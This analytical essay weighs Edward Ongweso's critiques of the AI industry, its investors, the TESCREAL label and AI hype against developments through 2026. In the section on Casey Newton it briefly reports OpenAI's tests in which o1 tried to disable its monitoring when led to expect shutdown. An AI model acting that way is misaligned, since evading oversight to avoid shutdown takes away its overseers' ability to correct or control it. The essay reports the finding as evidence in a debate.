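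*AI, indulgences, and the false promise of salvation*, published in The Tech Bubble in June 2025, returns to the theme of religion, using Martin Luther's criticisms of indulgences to revisit Ongweso's earlier arguments about AI. The medieval Church granted indulgences to reduce the punishment for sins, and by Luther's time its agents were selling them. Elsewhere Ongweso describes this as a comparison between AI hype and the Church's "indulgence economy". The comparison fits an industry that asks people to make sacrifices now for a salvation they can't inspect, but it fits less well for products that work, such as a coding assistant, because buyers can quickly see whether the code runs.

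In *Who's Going to Save the World?*, a newsletter for the podcast The Dig, Ongweso writes that capitalism's owners see AI as their last chance to rescue it from "stagnation, democracy, and China". He also reports Peter Thiel's view that people who fear the coming upheaval are practically inviting the Antichrist into their homes. "Well, my door is wide open," Ongweso replies. By then he no longer needed O'Gieblyn to identify the theology, because Thiel was openly using it to argue against caution.

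### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

In the same 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows an old idea from economics to sort people who want to restrict AI into Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the bans because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who want government licences to keep out competitors, along with any critic of AI who draws a salary from a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet.

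Ongweso had accused the same executives of the same thing a month earlier. He shares Andreessen's doubts about existential risk, but "for opposite reasons", because Andreessen "and his ilk are the real existential risk". This accusation gives no more reason for doubt than Ongweso's earlier essay did.

His second answer is better. He points out that Andreessen has no category for people who lose from the pursuit of AI, such as the workers who train models and moderate content. These people, whose objections are the hardest to dismiss, may want restrictions without being moral crusaders or profiteers, much as a miner may want a safety law.

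Ongweso also applies the test of self-interest to Andreessen. Andreessen wants private companies to "build AI as fast and aggressively as they can", and he invests in such companies. He says that the United States must beat China because China uses AI for authoritarian control, yet his firm was seeking money from Saudi Arabia. This is fair evidence that Andreessen doesn't apply his principle consistently. It doesn't settle whether China would pull ahead if American companies slowed down, which Ongweso doesn't really address.

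### TESCREAL and the people who want to stop

Ongweso borrows Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL to connect Andreessen with Kurzweil and the effective altruists. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists both look forward to people settling space and becoming new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence soon. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.

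Gebru and Torres made the full case in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They argue that the seven ideologies overlap, share origins in twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. In their view, the bundle lets its followers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

Ongweso put it more strongly a year before that paper. He wrote that these philosophies promise a future full of wonders, but only if "the already powerful never face any barriers to remaking the world".

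The writer Ozy Brennan criticizes the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, but accepts that it has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths.

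Brennan also argues that longtermists rarely act on their wilder thought experiments, and that much of their disagreement with Torres is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change causes extinction. A longtermist should therefore care more about climate change than other people do, and ranks AI higher only because it seems even more dangerous.

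But Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled point for "getting off the crazy train," effective altruists' phrase for abandoning an argument before it leads them to a monstrous conclusion. This supports Ongweso's complaint about vague limits.

The best reply to Brennan is to narrow the claim. In an explainer of the paper, Globaia says that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and that the argument concerns the people who set the goals of the race and "write its cheques". The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matters less to this narrower claim. Yudkowsky's early help to DeepMind still counts, even though he later wanted to stop AI development. People who expect AI to decide the fate of humanity have reason to build it first and to be terrified of it, and quite a few have felt both ways.

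Ongweso's version of the argument is wrong as written. Yudkowsky supports an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing AI, even nuclear powers, and it is hard to think of a larger barrier to the already powerful. The July essay identifies two schools of thought, Kurzweil's and Andreessen's. Both are optimistic, so neither accounts for people who want to halt AI development. This is a serious omission, especially since a halt would also hurt the companies Ongweso opposes. His case against Andreessen is much stronger because it is based on what Andreessen proposes and invests in, and doesn't depend on the acronym.

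### Racehorses and plantations

Ongweso supports his view of the industry with two histories. The first, about eugenics, comes from Malcolm Harris's book *Palo Alto*, which Ongweso discusses in The Nation's *Eugenics, Environmental Ruin, and Surveillance*. Harris begins with the horse farm where the railway magnate Leland Stanford developed a "Palo Alto System" for producing champions at record speed. The system valued horses for their potential and accepted many broken legs.

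Stanford's university then applied similar ideas to people. Its professors studied "bionomics", or how living things respond to artificial environments, and its educators promoted the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. They wanted to find and advance gifted children and to keep the supposedly inferior ones from "diluting" the race. They also measured children's running speed, a test previously used on the horses.

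The July essay takes its remarks on eugenics from a different source, the essayist John Ganz, who compares today's reactionary technologists with right-wing engineers in Weimar Germany. Those engineers wanted advanced industry without liberalism, democracy or equality. Gebru and Torres, in a passage Bjarnason quotes in *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, note that California began its eugenics programme in 1909 and that the Nazis later used it as a template. But neither of Ongweso's 2023 essays quotes a living technology investor supporting eugenics. He asserts that the ideas lasted, and his evidence is mostly about segregation and pollution around Palo Alto.

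The second history, about plantations, comes from *Origin Stories*, an essay by Meredith Whittaker, his fellow guest on The Dig. The essay starts with Charles Babbage, the English inventor whose nineteenth-century calculating engines anticipated the computer. Babbage also wrote about managing factories, and advised owners to record how many workers each task needed and how fast they worked. Planters kept much the same records on enslaved people.

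Babbage also explained how to cut wages. An employer who hires one person for a whole job has to pay the rate for its hardest part all day, but if he splits the job up, he can pay less for the easy parts. Babbage's engines applied this division of labour to calculation. Whittaker concludes that the engines were tools for controlling mental work, built on methods that planters developed first.

Whittaker's evidence is strongest on the link between plantations and factories, since British industrialists read plantation manuals and could buy the same account books as planters. Her evidence on Babbage is thinner. He opposed slavery, and she writes that he reworked the planters' methods "knowingly or not". She also warns that there is "no easy equivalence" between slavery and factory work.

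Neither history can show what AI is for today. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, which lawyers now use to prove that employers discriminate. An origin is evidence about the present only if something has carried the old purpose forward. Ongweso suggests that investors may have done this, since they still look for the highest return at the lowest or least visible cost. If he is right about them, the evidence is in what they fund now, and he could make the case without discussing the horses.

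Ongweso relies on the histories most for his claim that regulation can't change the industry's character. The period Whittaker writes about counts against this. In 1833, the year it voted to end slavery in the West Indies, the British Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. The mills kept their machines and account books, and their owners went on making money, but the law restricted what they could do.

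## His case against AI boosterism: money, political power and the press

In his 2025 newsletter essays on the Silicon Valley Consensus, Ongweso turned to what investors are funding now. In September he wrote in The Tech Bubble that the "AI economy" has less to do with productivity or innovation than with an attempt to create a new political and economic order. In January 2026, soon after starting a four-part series on the AI bubble, he explained the idea again at *One Year Later* (2026), a Data & Society panel on the Trump administration's AI policy.

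### Who is in the coalition

Ongweso describes a coalition of hyperscalers, venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms, conservatives and reactionaries. They disagree about a great deal, but he thinks they have converged on one project because each of them gains from overbuilding, overvaluing and overinvesting in computing infrastructure.

The hyperscalers supply most of the money. In Boston Review, Ongweso noted that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon alone outspent venture capitalists on AI two to one in 2023. In return they get a head start, because they will own the underlying infrastructure if something valuable emerges.

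Venture capitalists invest other people's money, which comes from pension funds, endowments and foundations. They charge an annual fee for managing it, as Ongweso explains in *Abolish Venture Capitalism*, and they buy large stakes in start-ups cheaply, hoping to sell them at a much higher valuation.

Fossil fuel companies build coal and gas plants to power data centres, and they buy cloud and AI services that raise their own output. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Blackstone hope to profit from the resulting deals.

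The political right provides state support for AI. Brian Chen, who moderated the panel for Data & Society, mentioned leases of federal land for data centres, faster permits and support for fossil fuel construction. Ongweso divides the right into three groups, following an essay on Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Financiers want a sleek state that guarantees their returns. Opponents of the New Deal want to shackle the state so that it can't protect workers or the environment. Anarcho-capitalists and "race realists" want to shatter it and set up their own governments in its place. These aims would presumably conflict eventually, since a shattered state can't guarantee returns, but for now all three groups benefit from weaker regulators.

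There is independent evidence that parts of this coalition work together. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies launched the AI Infrastructure Coalition in autumn 2025 in response to a growing revolt against data centres. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a founding member. The campaign group Moms Clean Air Force quotes a co-chair saying that the coalition works "hand in glove with the Trump Administration", and counts $273 million that technology bosses gave to support Trump. More than $240 million of that came from Musk, however, who is hardly representative of the whole industry. The New Republic's *Why Tech Companies Are Joining the GOP-Oil Alliance* adds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, a trivial sum for them.

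The coalition doesn't always win. Knuth and Yau write for the Climate and Community Institute that in May 2025, lobbyists for the same four companies and for major venture capitalists backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Republican-majority Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The state also has its own aims. Alondra Nelson, who helped run science policy under President Biden, told the panel that the Trump administration steers the AI industry heavily, by buying stakes in companies such as Intel and controlling exports, and so is not really deregulating it. Ongweso's account explains well what the companies want from government, but is less helpful for understanding the actions of a government that takes a stake in one firm and, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, makes another withdraw its best products.

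### How overbuilding can pay even if AI disappoints

Companies that build far more than they can use would normally lose money. Ongweso thinks the coalition's members can still profit, much as Uber and its investors did, by turning inflated valuations into political power and favourable rules. He says they care little about what the technology turns out to be, as long as the boom lasts long enough for them to "cash out and liquidate" or "lock in their position as first movers".

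Investors can profit from an AI start-up even if its technology never works. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up, and a few years later other investors value the whole company at $10 billion. The first investor can sell half the stake for $500 million, fifty times the original investment, before anyone knows whether the product will make money. If it fails, the buyers bear the loss on those shares.

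A hyperscaler can't leave so easily, because it holds buildings, chips and long leases, so it has to rely on locking in customers. New Left Review describes a scenario in which, within a couple of years, companies have built AI so deeply into their work that they can't do without it, and the technology firms can make them pay. But companies will only build their work around AI if it is fairly useful. Ongweso's argument about the biggest spenders therefore fails if AI turns out to be of little use.

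Being first may not help much either. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier suggests that demand could shift to smaller models that people run on their own computers and phones. The data centres would then resemble the fibre-optic cable of the early 2000s. Several companies that laid it went bankrupt, and later firms used it cheaply.

Ongweso's remark that the coalition doesn't care about the technology is therefore too broad. Ongweso himself cites David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, on the gap between AI spending and revenue. But *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) reports that Cahn says technology companies now have to deliver AGI. Companies in that position must care a great deal about what they get for their money. The remark fits founders and early investors much better.

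Some people accept that AI is a bubble and like it for that reason. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* argues that a bubble coordinates investment. In the 1990s, internet providers made online shops a better investment, the shops made advertising a better investment, and advertising paid for free content that gave people a reason to buy internet access. Ongweso describes a similar process in which technology firms, investors and energy companies encourage each other to invest, but he asks who gets hurt if they are wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites Deutsche Bank's warning that the United States might already have been in recession without the AI spending. If so, millions of people who never chose to bet on AI could lose their jobs when the spending stops.

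### The dispute with Casey Newton

Journalists matter in Ongweso's account because a start-up's valuation depends on what people believe about it. He lists "hoodwinking an often incurious tech media" among the ways start-ups and their investors inflate valuations. In December 2024 he accused one journalist of such incuriosity.

After attending a conference on AI in Berkeley, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his newsletter Platformer. Those outside the industry mostly believed that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who built or studied it believed that AI "is real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp.

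Newton gave three kinds of evidence that AI was real. First, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Second, technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. Although such companies often make mistakes, he thought this much money signaled that they had "already seen something real". Third, he listed things AI had done in 2024, such as halving an Australian bank's customer losses from scams and detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

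Newton was criticising Gary Marcus, who had publicised each new model's mistakes only for the next model to get the same questions right. Newton called this staring at the floor of AI's abilities while its builders raised the ceiling. He also described OpenAI's own tests of o1, in which the model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases when testers gave it a goal and led it to believe that they would shut it down. Newton's "phony comfort" was the belief that all of this would soon go away.

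Three days later, Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called the two camps useless at best. He objected that Newton's scheme left out the companies' finances, the harms AI already does, and the politics and economics behind it. He also objected that it didn't explain why workplaces were adopting AI or what the quarter of a trillion dollars was buying. "We are just being sold something indistinguishable from corporate copy," he wrote, in a passage that Marcus quotes in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*.

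Ongweso also took up a point from Marcus's *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that an AI doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous. A model that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or pick the wrong target for a weapon. David Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, gives the example of ShotSpotter in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. The company sold American cities a system for locating gunfire by sound. The system had a high error rate, so police wasted time and money on false alarms and harassed people who had done nothing. If nobody had believed the sales pitch, only the company's investors would have suffered.

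Some of Ongweso's criticism is unfair. He suggested that Newton would overlook deepfakes and killer drones as long as enough people used chatbots, but Newton had named a present harm, a steep rise in attempted cyberattacks on Amazon, and had previously reported on deepfakes. But Ongweso was right that Newton mixed up different technologies. Newton said he meant generative AI, yet Marcus suspected that several items on Newton's list came from more specialised systems.

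Newton and Ongweso disagree most deeply about what the spending on AI shows. Newton took it as a sign that the technology works. Ongweso thinks people can profit from the spending whether or not the technology works, so he takes it only as a sign that somebody expects to make money. Ongweso has the better argument, because Newton's own examples of crypto and clean technology show how much investors will spend on a mistake. But his argument leaves open whether AI works, and he didn't offer a way to find out.

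Paris Marx took Ongweso's side in Disconnect and described a pattern in the press, citing the journalist Sam Harnett's finding that reporters covering the gig economy had picked up the industry's vocabulary, such as "sharing economy", and so let companies like Uber set the terms of debate. Newton had said earlier in 2024 that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto. That is a reason to read him warily, though he could still be right about AI.

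Newton defended his two camps in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Karpf thought Newton was still missing the point, but conceded that sceptics had often refused to admit how fast AI was improving. He argued that "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured". When Sam Altman says that AI will solve all of physics, he is trying to raise money, and he won't have to return any of it if he is wrong.

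### Whether AI was overhyped: capability

By late 2026 Newton had clearly won the argument about progress. Marcus had argued in December 2024 that returns from larger models were diminishing, but AI systems kept improving quickly, whether or not he was right about that method. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

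AI agents have also improved at paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, researchers give agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which means it still failed on more than half of the projects.

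The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

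Ongweso might point out that Todd is the effective altruist who wrote about harmful careers with William MacAskill. But anyone can check the forecasts against what happened. Someone who dismissed the executives' predictions as sales talk would have predicted events less accurately over this period than someone who believed them but discounted them slightly.

This weakens the arguments Ongweso has made that assume AI will disappoint. In 2023 he was a guest on the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Abolish Venture Capital*, which presented AI as the latest venture-funded technology to fall short of its marketing. At the January 2026 panel he repeated a challenge from Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who had said that nobody could name a trillion-dollar problem for AI to solve.

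Wages are an obvious candidate for Covello's problem. *‘We could hit a wall’* describes the appeal of AGI as profitable work without the cost of human labour. If AI companies achieve that, Covello's objection fails, but Ongweso's older complaint about employers using technology to control and replace workers gets much stronger. An AI that can do 41% of freelance projects gives a client more bargaining power over freelancers than one that can do 2.5%. More capable AI probably makes surveillance more powerful too, since a system that works will catch more people.

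His point about weak AI also still holds. Employers and police forces can buy a bad product even when good ones exist, and they may find it harder to tell the difference when AI in general is doing so well.

### Whether AI was overhyped: the money

In January 2026, Ongweso said that AI companies had spent more than $600–700 billion since 2023 and faced a $500 billion revenue gap. He argued that to earn a return, they would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year "forever" and most people on the planet as subscribers.

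Revenue has grown faster than this suggests. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. They didn't need most of humanity to subscribe, because businesses pay far more than individuals do. Prof G Media cites The Economist's finding that corporate spending on AI rose thirteenfold from 2025 to 2026. An unnamed company spent $500 million in one month after it forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude.

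Some of that money was wasted. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and Microsoft, Salesforce and others have begun to restrict AI to uses that have proved their worth. Ongweso had said that firms were adopting AI en masse without any tangible effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies did report an effect on operating profit, but strikingly, that share had not risen despite so much extra spending.

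Infrastructure spending is much larger than revenue. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in. At July's combined rate of $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would take thirty years to earn $3 trillion. This comparison is too harsh, because their revenue is growing quickly, the hyperscalers have other customers, and the total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Still, even if all $100 billion were new since January, it would fill only a fifth of the gap that Ongweso described.

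Investors became nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, ending about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters cited doubts about financing and returns among the reasons, along with worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

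It is hard to say whether this confirms Ongweso's view. He has never given a date for the crash, and he expects the coalition's political power to keep the bubble going, so his view would fit either a fall in prices or a recovery. It would be easier to test if he said what would count against it. John Higgins of Capital Economics, a research firm, makes a more testable claim in Fortune (2026). He suggests that the bubble may be in technology companies' earnings as well as their share prices, which can be checked by watching whether profits fall.

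Other critics base the bubble argument on the technology itself. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, writes that the industry's strategy of adding more data and computing power "must fail". American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) blames powerful interests, much as Ongweso does, but also calls the technology unrealistic. The results of 2026 make both arguments look weaker. But those results don't address a worry that the economist Duncan Weldon describes in *Is the AI bubble about to go pop*. AI could work extremely well and still not earn money fast enough to cover the spending, just as railways worked but lost investors fortunes.

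Ongweso would do better to rely on Weldon's version. Instead, he has followed Covello in stressing that e-commerce was cheap from the start, whereas AI is expensive. This is a fair reply to people who expect AI to repeat the success of online shopping, but railways were also expensive and still transformed the economy.

### What he would do instead

Ongweso's remedies don't depend on AI failing. In Boston Review, he proposes taxing venture capitalists' stakes in start-ups heavily, or letting the Internal Revenue Service value those stakes, to bring down the valuations that give the investors their power. If a higher valuation brought a bigger tax bill every year, investors would have less reason to inflate it. But a young company's shares have no market price, so officials would have to estimate one, and founders might owe tax on shares they couldn't sell.

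The larger problem is that such a tax would target venture capitalists. Ongweso's own figures show that three technology giants were already outspending them in 2023. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $539 billion in AI capital spending for 2026, and much of that comes from companies with huge profits from advertising, shopping and software. "Abolish venture capital" is therefore a weaker response to Microsoft than it was to Uber.

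Ongweso draws on the law professor Saule Omarova's plan for a National Investment Authority as a public alternative. It would invest in public projects, such as green energy with well-paid jobs. It could also lend in emergencies, buy into failing firms and restructure them for public purposes. That last power would matter most if the AI boom collapsed, because the government could take over bankrupt data centres instead of rescuing their owners. Ongweso would also cut venture capital off from pension money, and use seized datasets and algorithms for a different kind of research. He doesn't want the state to end up running public versions of Google and BlackRock.

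In The New York Times, the columnist Farhad Manjoo defended venture capital as perhaps the worst way to fund inventions except for all the others. He credited it with the remote-work tools that held up much of the economy during the pandemic. Ongweso replies in *Abolish Venture Capitalism* that research shows investors chase trends and favour well-connected white men, and that the benefits are secondary to the surveillance and exploitation. The research is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that a public investor would choose better.

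Public ownership might not give the public any control either. The Trump administration's stake in Intel is public equity, and Ongweso considers that administration part of the coalition he wants to break up. The power to seize data centres would pass to whoever won the next election.

He ends the 2023 essay by calling on people to "vie for power over the entire system of technological development", but he doesn't say which institutions would give them a vote. The fights over data centres are the closest they have come to having one so far. About 70% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, oppose building AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Spotlight PA (2026). In other surveys, conservative Republicans are more opposed than moderate ones, so the political right is a less dependable member of the coalition than its donors might hope. The Institute for New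 Economic Thinking reports that data centre projects worth tens of billions of dollars fell through in 2025.

Residents can fight these projects with powers that local governments already have, without first abolishing venture capital. But a county board can only refuse to approve a building. It can't decide what the models are for or who profits from them, which are the decisions Ongweso most wants the public to make.
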